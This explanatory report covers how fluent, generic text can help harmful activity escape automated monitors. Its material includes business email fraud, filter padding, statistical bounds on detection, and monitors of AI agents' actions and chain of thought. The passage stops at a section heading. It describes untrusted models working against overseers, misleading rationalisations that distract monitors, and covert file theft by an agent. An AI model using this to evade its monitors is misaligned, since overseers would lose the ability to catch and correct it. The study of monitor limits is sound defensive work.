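# Fluent generic text as camouflage against automated monitors

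## Monitors, the signals they read, and how ordinary text can mislead them

An automated monitor reads messages or tracks a software agent's activity, and flags what looks harmful. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Other monitors screen product reviews and social media accounts, and AI developers now run them on their own models during long tasks. Many monitors rely largely on wording, which works only when harmful text is worded differently from harmless text. Camouflage here means accompanying harmful activity with text that resembles harmless text closely enough to make a monitor less likely to flag the activity.

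A theft from a public school district in Grand Rapids, Michigan, shows how plain such text can be. *Accounts deceivable* (Suderman, 2022), citing a Secret Service affidavit, reports that someone broke into a human resources employee's email account and asked a colleague in finance to change the bank account that received the district's health insurance payments. The emails were brief and polite ("Please kindly update" the records, one read), and the colleague made the change. Police put the loss at $2.8 million.

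Police call this type of fraud business email compromise. Criminals take over a business account, or pretend to be its owner, and persuade someone to send money. Reported losses in the United States came to nearly $2.4 billion in 2021, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion for 2025. A filter looking for misspellings or threats would have found little to flag in the Grand Rapids emails, because they came from a real employee's account and asked for something that finance departments do all the time.

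### From message to alert

A monitor reads a record of what a sender or an agent has produced. For an email, this may be the body, the sender's address, the links and the attachments. The monitor usually outputs a score that rises with suspicion, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms.

Responses to an alert vary. A mail filter typically moves the message to a junk folder before anyone has looked at it, while a marketplace may hide a suspect review or pass it to a moderator. For AI systems, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists automated safeguards and human review as the two possible responses. Some developers use several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers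 before the human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. The layers above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If later layers receive only what earlier ones pass on, text that lowers the first score can keep a case from reaching a person.

An LLM monitor is a large language model instructed to judge whether a text or an agent's activity is harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitors are now commonly used on AI agents. A monitor may review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading it for signs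 of an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. All of this depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer relevant properties of an AI system's behaviour from what it can observe.

### Wording and conduct

Content signals are evidence from the wording of a text, and behavioural signals are evidence from what a sender or agent does, including timing, volume, links, requests, tool use and effects. A case usually offers both.

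| What the monitor watches | A content signal | A behavioural signal |
|---|---|---|
| An email | Spelling mistakes and threats of a closed account | A request to pay into an account the firm has never used |
| A product review | Lavish praise with no detail about the product | Forty reviews from one account in an hour |
| An AI agent | A written plan that mentions avoiding a check | A tool call that opens passwords the task does not need |

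Requests are hard to classify as either content or behavioural signals. A monitor has to read an email to find out that it asks for a change of bank details, but the evidence is the action requested, which is the same whether the wording is curt or courteous. Computer code raises a similar difficulty. Code and the comments a programmer or an agent writes beside it are both text, but only the code has effects when it runs. A comment describing a deletion as routine tidying is a content signal, and the deletion itself is a behavioural one.

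The distinction matters because wording is usually easier to change than conduct. A thief can phrase a request in many ways but still has to name an account to receive the money. In Grand Rapids, the account number was the part of the message that rewording could not have made harmless.

Behavioural signals do not always reveal an attack. Suderman also describes a San Francisco nonprofit that lost $650,000 after thieves took over its bookkeeper's email account, joined a long existing thread and asked to change the wire instructions for a grant recipient. The sender's address and the conversation were both genuine, so several behavioural signals would have looked normal. The new payment instructions could still have been checked, but only against a record kept outside the inbox.

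### Fluent text and generic text

The Grand Rapids emails did contain one clue, the phrase "Please kindly update", which the employee whose account sent them later told police she never uses. The phrase is unremarkable in office email generally and stands out only when compared with her usual writing.

Fluency and genericness are separate properties of text. Fluent text is grammatical, natural and free of the errors that once marked fraud. Generic text is close to what is most typical for its kind, with few distinguishing details. A badly spelled notice that an account is about to close is generic but not fluent, while a letter from an eccentric but gifted writer is fluent but not generic.

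Fluency and genericness remove different kinds of evidence. Fluent text has few of the mistakes that can expose a fraud, and the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that AI tools can correct human errors that might otherwise serve as warning signs. A generic message lacks particulars, so it looks like thousands of honest ones, and there are mathematical limits on how much any monitor can learn from such text.

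Language models produce fluent, generic text by default. The fluency comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, most of it grammatical. Developers then tune the resulting "base model" to be a useful assistant, partly by having people compare or rate answers and training the model towards the answers they prefer.

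Much of the genericness seems to enter at that second stage. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer familiar text for its own sake, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers measured an answer's typicality by the probability that a base model gave to its wording. More typical answers earned higher helpfulness scores. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

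A small bias of this kind can grow in training. Suppose several answers to a prompt are equally good. In the standard formula for this type of tuning, the tuned model gives each of them a probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

and β sets how strongly training holds the tuned model to the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already the most common. Take α = 0.57 and, purely for illustration, β = 0.1. Then γ is 6.7, and an answer that the base model produced twice as often as a rival comes out about 104 times as often after tuning.

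Raters' taste is probably not the whole cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one family of open models, Olmo 3, through successive stages of tuning on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. One line of models lost 62% of the base model's diversity in the first step, before any preference training, when it learned to imitate worked answers from two other models. The two fully tuned lines ended with 38% and 34% of the original diversity. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without imitation or preference training, kept 93%. The tuned models lost more variety in meaning than in wording, and often expressed the same content in varied vocabulary.

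In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Different models also shared phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, two models from different companies both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

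Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study's only comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look dissimilar. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, so some of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of it.

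Neither group had collected human answers to the same prompts. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt. The average similarity of answers was 0.657 between different people, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's answers and those of different people. Basque was the only language in which different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

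This seems good evidence that models answer open-ended questions more uniformly than people do, but it is weaker evidence about camouflage. The prompts were questions for a chatbot, not payment requests or product reviews, and answers that resemble one another do not necessarily resemble honest human writing. A model's house style could even make its text easier to pick out. The typicality result is more relevant to whether model text resembles ordinary text, since it measures closeness to what a base model learned from existing writing. Models are also generic only by default. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a change of prompt reliably increases the variety of answers.

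### Error rates and the base rate

Two rates measure how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. To work out how likely a particular alert is to be right, an analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

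Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 900 of the harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Most people would call this monitor accurate, but about 92% of its 10,890 alerts are false.

This happens because harmful messages are rare. If 10% of the messages were harmful, the same monitor would raise 90,000 true alerts and 9,000 false ones, so about 91% of its alerts would be right. At the original base rate, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, about one-eleventh of its current rate, to get half of its alerts right while still catching 90% of the harmful messages.

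Camouflage makes this worse. Suppose more ordinary wording lowers the scores of harmful messages, so that the monitor catches only half of them at the old threshold. The operator can either accept the misses or lower the threshold until the monitor again catches 90%, which also flags more honest mail. The table shows the results of both choices, using invented rates for the camouflaged cases.

| Situation | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
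|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Camouflage, old threshold | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| Camouflage, lower threshold (5% false positives) | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

At two minutes per alert, the original monitor creates 363 hours of review, and the one with the lower threshold creates 1,695. Reviewers with that workload are likely to skim, or to let a machine close most cases.

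### What a monitor may be asked

A monitor looking for bad text may have to decide whether a machine wrote the text, whether the text or the activity around it is harmful, or whether its author is acting in bad faith. People often speak of these as a single task, "detection", but nearly every combination of answers is possible.

Machine-written text can be harmless, as when an honest supplier has a chatbot tidy up an invoice reminder. The FBI likewise notes that creating or distributing synthetic content is not inherently illegal. The Grand Rapids emails were harmful and in bad faith, but nothing in Suderman's account suggests that a language model was involved. A detector of machine writing would therefore flag the supplier's reminder and could well miss the Grand Rapids emails.

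Harm and bad faith also don't always occur together. AISI's list of what overseers may need to detect in AI systems begins with mistakes, which can cause harm without any ill will, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files. A fraudster's first message, by contrast, may be a harmless greeting sent only to see whether someone will reply. A monitor checking for harm could correctly classify that message as harmless.

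Bad faith is the hardest of the three to judge from wording, because a person acting in bad faith has reason to write what a person acting in good faith would write. The same is true of an untrusted model, which may be working against its overseers, so they cannot treat its statements as evidence of good conduct. Overseers may not know whether a given model is untrusted, and this question has become more pressing as developers give agents longer tasks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

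## Why text drawn from the normal range carries little evidence

How much a text's wording should count against its sender depends on how likely a harmful sender is to write it compared with a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Given the base rate of harmful messages, a monitor can update the odds of harm by multiplying them by this ratio. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999. A ratio of 11 raises them to 11 to 999, a probability of about 1.1%, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

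The table applies this to payment emails sorted by tone, with invented shares.

| Wording | Share of harmless emails | Share of harmful emails | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and polite | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.09% |
| Terse or oddly phrased | 28% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.06% |
| Urgent or threatening | 2% | 22% | 11 | 1.1% |

Most of the frauds here sound routine, and their wording slightly lowers the estimated chance of harm. Routine wording could never raise that estimate by much. Even if every fraudster wrote routine, polite emails, the likelihood ratio for that category would be 100% divided by 70%, or 1.43, and the chance of harm would rise from 0.10% to 0.14%. More generally, if a share q of harmless text falls into a category, the likelihood ratio for that category cannot exceed 1/q. Therefore, only wording that is rare in harmless text can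 be strong evidence of harm.

A monitor can try to overcome this limit by drawing finer distinctions, for instance by comparing each email with its sender's usual writing, as the Grand Rapids employee did with "Please kindly update". Such distinctions are hard to draw in generic text because it has few details.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, at a given false positive rate, no test has a higher true positive rate than one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Real monitors do worse because they have to estimate both probabilities from examples. If harmful senders write exactly as harmless ones do, every ratio is 1, and a monitor that judges by wording can do no better than flag messages at random, however capable it is.

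Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, has a definition of security based on the same idea. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed measuring security by the relative entropy between ordinary messages and messages with hidden contents. This is the average, over ordinary messages, of the logarithm of the ratio between a message's probabilities under the two distributions. When it is zero, the distributions are identical, and even an observer who knows both cannot tell from a message whether it has hidden contents. A fraudulent email differs in that its request is in plain view, with no second message hidden inside it.

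### Total variation distance

Harmful text seldom matches harmless text exactly, so it helps to have a number for how far apart they are. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts:

TV = the maximum, over all sets of texts A, of | P(A if harmful) − P(A if harmless) |

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. The largest difference in the table is for urgent or threatening emails, where 22% minus 2% gives a TV of 0.2.

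A limit on detection follows in one step. At any threshold, a monitor flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set among harmful messages, and its false positive rate is the probability of the same set among harmless ones. These cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any set, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to derive a limit on performance across all thresholds. They studied human and machine writing, but the result holds for any two distributions. The limit applies to the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5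 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Write x for the false positive rate. The curve can be no higher than x + TV until that sum reaches 1, at x = 1 − TV, and no higher than 1 after that. Adding the areas under the sloping part and the flat part gives

AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, a 1% false positive rate means 9,990 false alerts at any TV, but the number of harmful messages the monitor can catch varies a great deal with TV.

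| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most harmful messages caught, of 1,000 | Highest share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 210 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 510 | 4.9% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 900 | 8.3% |

At TV = 0.2, the monitor catches at most 21% of the harmful messages and misses at least 790. Lowering the threshold to catch 900 would raise the false positive rate to at least 70%, which means at least 699,300 false alerts and, at two minutes per alert, more than 23,000 hours of review. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, catching 90% at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, so harmful and harmless text would have to overlap very little.

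These figures are upper limits, and a monitor may fall well short of them. Sadasivan and colleagues show that a monitor can reach the limit in a specially constructed case, where some of the harmful text uses wording that harmless authors never produce. With TV = 0.2, this would be true of a fifth of harmful messages, and the monitor could flag all of those without a false alarm. In the email example, honest senders also write urgently now and then, so a monitor allowed a 1% false positive rate can flag only half of the urgent emails. It catches 11% of the frauds instead of 21%, and its AUROC is at best 0.62.

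The value 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody can calculate TV exactly for real email, because that would require the probability of every possible text. Simpler quantities, such as word frequencies in fake and genuine reviews, can be compared but capture only part of the difference. Sadasivan and colleagues sorted the vocabulary of GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. At every sequence length they tried, the larger the model, the closer its output was to a collection of web text by this coarse measure. This fits their assumption that better models write more like people, but it doesn't measure how close harmful text is to harmless text.

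Other researchers objected that the true distance between human and machine text is close to 1. A language model picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, which can produce only a small fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that no monitor could compute this difference in a reasonable time. They prove that the same limit holds, with a negligible correction, for monitors restricted to feasible computation. The limit on a practical monitor therefore depends on the distance it could exploit, which may be much smaller than the true one.

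### Evidence from many messages

A low limit on detection from one message does not imply a low limit for a hundred. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replying to the claim that detection is impossible when TV is small. Their example is a Twitter account with many posts. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, the same bounds apply to the whole collection, and its TV approaches 1 as posts accumulate, as long as the TV for a single post is above zero.

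Suppose a certain greeting opens 40% of harmless messages and 60% of harmful ones, so that TV is again 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a message with the greeting and 0.67 for one without it. If messages are independent, their ratios multiply, so a sender who uses the greeting in 60 of 100 messages has a combined ratio of 1.5⁶⁰ × (2/3)⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If 0.1% of senders are harmful, the chance that this sender is harmful rises from 0.1% to 77%, although no single message has a ratio above 1.5.

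| Messages seen per sender | Flag the sender if the greeting appears in | Harmless senders flagged | Harmful senders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | that message | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 8 or more | 1.2% | 17% |
| 25 | 16 or more | 1.3% | 42% |
| 100 | 52 or more | 1.0% | 96% |

With one message and a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would catch only 1.5% of harmful senders. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of messages needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. This applies when the evidence is spread thinly across messages, as it is with the greeting. Evidence builds up faster when it is concentrated in some of the messages. If a fifth of harmful messages contained a phrase that no honest sender uses, ten messages would expose 89% of harmful senders.

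Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopaedia passages, with GPT-2 as the machine author. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. An increase fits the theory, but this one looks too large to come from pooling alone. If the classifier's scores for human and machine text followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to only about 0.81.

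Pooling can also reveal how common something is without revealing who did it. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduces a method that estimates the proportion of machine-modified text in a collection without judging any single document. It uses reference texts written by experts and by models, along with words such as "commendable" that models overuse. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports the method's estimate that language models wrote or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at four AI conferences. That estimate gives an editor no good reason to accuse any particular reviewer.

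Some developers already group evidence by user. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system then summarises those summaries together, usually for one user at a time. This helps because a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and it may be possible to tell which from a long series of requests but not from a single one.

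All of this assumes that the texts are independent, and often they aren't. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document tend to be correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for a stack of essays to test. If the scores of 100 messages have an average pairwise correlation of 0.1, the messages provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. The wording of a hundred copies of one template provides no more evidence than the wording of a single copy, although the copying itself is a behavioural signal. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, where stronger dependence means that more texts are needed.

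Pooling also requires grouping the right messages. If a harmful sender uses a hundred accounts and sends one message from each, the monitor can't pool the messages unless it can link the accounts. A stolen account such as the one in Grand Rapids poses the opposite problem, because nearly all its messages are genuine. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews the statistics of such mixtures, in which only a small share of a group comes from the second distribution. If 5% of an account's messages are harmful and the TV between harmful and honest messages is 0.2, the account's overall mix of messages differs from honest mail by a TV of only 0.01. By the 1/TV² rule, the monitor would need about 400 times as many messages as it would for an account that sends only harmful ones.

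A monitor can't detect some mixtures of ordinary and unusual messages, however many messages it reads. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* derives a detection boundary for cases where the unusual items become rarer as the group grows. When those items are too rare and differ too little from the rest, a group that contains them becomes indistinguishable from one that doesn't, even as the group grows without limit.

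A monitor that rechecks a sender after every message also risks a false alarm each time. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) treats the problem as a series of bets. An imaginary stake grows when a source's texts look machine-written and, on average, does not grow when a person wrote them. The monitor raises an alert once the stake passes a fixed level, which keeps the chance of ever accusing a human author below a chosen limit, no matter how many texts it checks.

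### A harmful message still has to work

The main limit on camouflage is that a fraudulent email has to include something that serves the fraud, such as an account number, a link to a fake login page or an attachment. A fraudster who copied honest email perfectly, requests included, would gain nothing. The wording around a request can come from the middle of the normal range, but the request itself may have to lie outside it.

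Suppose that 0.2% of harmless messages ask the recipient to send payments to a new account, and that all 1,000 harmful messages in the million do. The request then has a likelihood ratio of 500, and TV is at least 0.998. A monitor that flags every such request catches all 1,000 harmful messages and raises 1,998 false alerts, so a third of its alerts are correct. With wording at TV = 0.2, the best possible monitor caught 210, and only 2.1% of its alerts were correct. These shares are invented too, but the advantage comes from the 1/q rule. The request can have a high ratio because honest senders rarely make it, while a polite tone is too common among them to have one.

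The wording may still not help tell the frauds from the honest requests among those 2,998 alerts. Someone would have to check each one outside the inbox, but checking 2,998 requests is far more feasible than checking a million.

How much the constraint helps depends on the kind of harm. A fake review does harm just by being read, so it need not contain an unusual request. Actions can also look ordinary. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes an agent copying an image, which could be part of a backup or a covert theft of files. A monitor given only the low-level actions classified one such theft as harmless, but a monitor also given the agent's reasoning classified it correctly. An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, so that only the combination is unusual.

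Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors that judge an AI agent's actions with monitors that judge content, using about 6,200 agent transcripts. In one set, a malicious instruction reached the agent inside the output of a tool, such as an email it had opened. The action monitors had an AUROC of 0.99 on this set, while the content monitors had 0.52, barely better than guessing. The design probably explains much of the gap, because the harmless transcripts also contained malicious instructions, which the agent refused to follow. The text that reached the agent was therefore much the same in both groups, with a TV near 0, and the groups differed mainly in what the agent did.

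On a second set, where users had split harmful goals into innocent-looking requests, the action monitors scored 0.95. They were much worse at flagging the harm at the right moment, after the agent's first harmful commitment but before it completed the goal.

### Adding another kind of observation

The bounds hold for whatever a monitor observes, whether wording alone or wording together with links, timing and account history. An added observation can raise TV but never lower it, because the monitor can ignore the new information and still pick out any set of cases it could before. The size of the increase depends on what new information the observation provides. A second summary of the same email adds nothing, while the age of the bank account in the request might add a lot.

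*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an AI model's written reasoning. It compares an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt with one that also reads the chain of thought. Both try to predict some property of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. The gain in accuracy from the reasoning is between zero and √(2I), where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. Reasoning can also be highly informative about the output but contain no information about the property.

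Reading more text can make a real monitor perform worse, although it would not hurt an ideal one. Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall of real monitors to two errors. The monitor may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to (the information gap), or whether a given output has the property being monitored (elicitation error). They expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, and they list misleading rationalisations that distract the monitor as one of its known causes.

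## Spam and phishing filters before and after language models

Email filters have had to deal with camouflage for more than twenty years. The early ones were simple enough that a person could work out by hand how harmless words misled them. Many used naive Bayes, a method that Mehran Sahami and colleagues applied to junk mail in 1998 and that the programmer Paul Graham popularised in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*.

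### How a naive Bayes filter works

The filter starts from two collections of past mail, one of spam and one of harmless messages. For each word, it calculates a likelihood ratio by dividing the share of spam that contains the word by the share of harmless mail that does. If "rewards" appears in 5% of spam and 0.5% of harmless mail, its ratio is 10. If "notes" appears in 7% of spam and 10% of harmless mail, its ratio is 0.7. A word missing from one of the collections would have a ratio of zero or infinity, so the filter adds a small amount to every count.

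When a new message arrives, the filter looks up the ratio for each word and multiplies them all by the prior odds of spam. In practice, filters usually add logarithms, which gives the same result:

log-odds of spam = ln( P(spam) / P(harmless) ) + the sum, over the words in the message, of ln( P(word | spam) / P(word | harmless) )

A word raises the total if its ratio is above 1 and lowers it if its ratio is below 1. The filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Graham set his at a 90% chance of spam, or log-odds of 2.2.

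The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. In fact, a message containing "gift" is more likely than most to contain "card", so the filter counts some evidence twice. This did little harm as long as the repeated evidence favored the correct classification, since the total only had to be on the correct side of the threshold.

### Padding a message with harmless words

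Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior log-odds are 0. A message contains three words that are each 10 times as common in spam as in honest mail. Each adds 2.3, for a total of 6.9, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the message is spam. The sender then adds twenty words that are slightly more common in honest mail, each with a ratio of 0.7. Each subtracts about 0.36, for a total of 7.1. The log-odds fall to −0.2, and the filter now puts the chance of spam at 44%, even though the three suspicious words are still in the message.

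This happens partly because the filter assumes that words occur independently. If the twenty words came from a single passage and always appeared together, they would amount to one observation with a ratio of 0.7, and the odds of spam would still be 700 to 1.

Graham's filter counted only the fifteen words in a message whose ratios were furthest from neutral. Retraining also helps, because once the spam collection includes padded messages, the padding words become more common in it and their ratios move towards 1. The table shows the example with both remedies applied.

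| How the filter scores the message | Log-odds | Odds of spam | Chance of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 6.9 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Padding, every word counted | −0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Padding, only the fifteen most telling words counted | 2.6 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| Padding, after retraining moves the ratios from 0.7 to 0.9 | 4.8 | 122 to 1 | 99% |

With the fifteen-word rule, the filter only just catches the padded spam here. It can fail if the padding includes words far more typical of honest mail, such as a colleague's name, because these take up places among the fifteen. Retraining needs fresh examples, so some padded spam gets through before the filter adapts. Retraining also hurts honest senders, because once "notes" stops counting in a message's favour, an honest email about a gift card has less to offset its suspicious words.

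In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) describe earlier work by Webb and colleagues on spam that contains legitimate content. Filters trained only on ordinary spam and ordinary legitimate mail performed poorly on these mixed messages, and naive Bayes did particularly badly.

### Sender reputation and authentication

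Filters also use evidence about where a message came from, which a spammer can't change by rewriting the text. Sender reputation is a score for an address, domain or server based on its past mail, such as how often recipients reported it as junk. Authentication checks whether a message came from the domain it names.

Receiving servers do most of this checking with three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which fails if someone alters the signed parts of the message. DMARC requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails. Varonis' *SpamGPT* recommends enforcing all three because they make it harder to impersonate a sender.

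A test by Josten and Weis suggests that a filter can depend heavily on evidence outside the message body. They ran a public collection of spam through SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter that combines a Bayesian classifier with fixed rules. In the first run, they anonymised the addresses and changed the date but otherwise kept the original headers, the technical lines that record details such as a message's route. SpamAssassin missed 38% of the spam. When they removed most of the headers without changing the text, it missed 91%.

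The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the messages that the filter had caught. SpamAssassin missed 107 of 1,135 reworded messages with headers (9.4%) and 101 of 137 without them (73.7%). The second group was small, and the two groups did not contain the same messages. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and the filter ran on its default settings. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how modern filters would perform, but the gap is in the expected direction, since rewording the body doesn't change the evidence in the headers.

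Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes attackers who set up DKIM on domains they controlled, including lookalikes of real domains. Other attackers send from ordinary accounts with a large provider. In CyberWire's *The phishing kit that thinks like a human* (2026), the researcher Piotr Wojtyla recalls a series of these attacks through Gmail, with polished AI-written text. Such mail can pass the checks for Gmail's domain and benefit from the good reputation of Google's servers. The security company Abnormal AI reports that a phishing kit first seen in October 2025 automates both the writing and the sending through Gmail. The Grand Rapids emails would probably have passed authentication too, since the thief used the employee's real account.

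Proofpoint, an email security company, claims that AI-written attacks also weaken filters that rely on behaviour alone, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Proofpoint promotes its own detection method, based on a message's intent, as the alternative, so the claim needs independent testing.

### Padding against AI-based filters

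The lookalike domains with DKIM signatures were part of a campaign that also used padding. Barracuda, which sells email security, reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million of these attacks since April. Recipients saw an urgent notice about expiring rewards or gift cards. The emails also contained hidden text that a filter would read, including random stories and notes in the style of a work project. The hidden text has the same effect on a filter that counts words as the twenty harmless words in the example, with "puppy" and "notes" offsetting "rewards" and "expires".

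Barracuda warns that hidden text can also mislead filters built on large language models. These filters often receive the email's source code with no indication of which parts are invisible. The model then judges the email's purpose from all of this text, most of which may be a harmless story that the recipient never sees. This differs from how hidden text misleads naive Bayes filters, which add up a score for each word.

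The million messages are only those that Barracuda caught, so the figure shows how widely attackers use padding but not how often it works. The practice had begun to return before 2026. *Too salty to handle*, from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reported a rise in irrelevant hidden content during monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025.

Hidden padding gives filters a new signal. A filter can compare what the recipient would see with the underlying source, as Barracuda recommends, and treat a large difference as suspicious. Legitimate newsletters also hide a little text, such as the preview line that appears in an inbox, but their senders have little reason to hide several paragraphs on an unrelated subject. Because such padding is rare in legitimate mail, it can have a high likelihood ratio. Barracuda also points out that AI tools let attackers write different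 filler for every email. That would defeat a filter that looks for exact copies, but comparing visible and hidden text works whatever the filler is about.

### How much malicious email do models write?

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to estimate how much malicious email language models write. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the study, which covered mail from February 2022 to April 2025. The team trained detectors of machine-written text and assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any earlier email that a detector flagged as a false positive, which let them estimate the detector's false-positive rate on real malicious mail.

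By April 2025, an estimated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages were machine-written. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but did not differ significantly in urgency. Some spam messages seemed to be reworded versions of one another, and Barracuda suspects that attackers were testing which wording worked best. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies.

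The study is better evidence than anecdotes about AI-written scams, but it sampled only malicious mail that Barracuda had detected. If polished messages get past Barracuda's filters more often, the study underestimates how common they are. The finding on urgency has the same weakness, because filters may miss calm messages more often. The early emails also can't be used to check whether the detectors' error rate stayed the same after 2022, as people's own writing changed.

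Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a higher estimate from an industry report, in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That standard is looser than requiring that a model wrote the message, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. They also cite reported losses of more than $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. This is far less than the $3 billion that the FBI's complaint centre lists for business email compromise in the same year, but victims can seldom tell what wrote the email that fooled them.

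### Tests on reworded phishing and on large mail services

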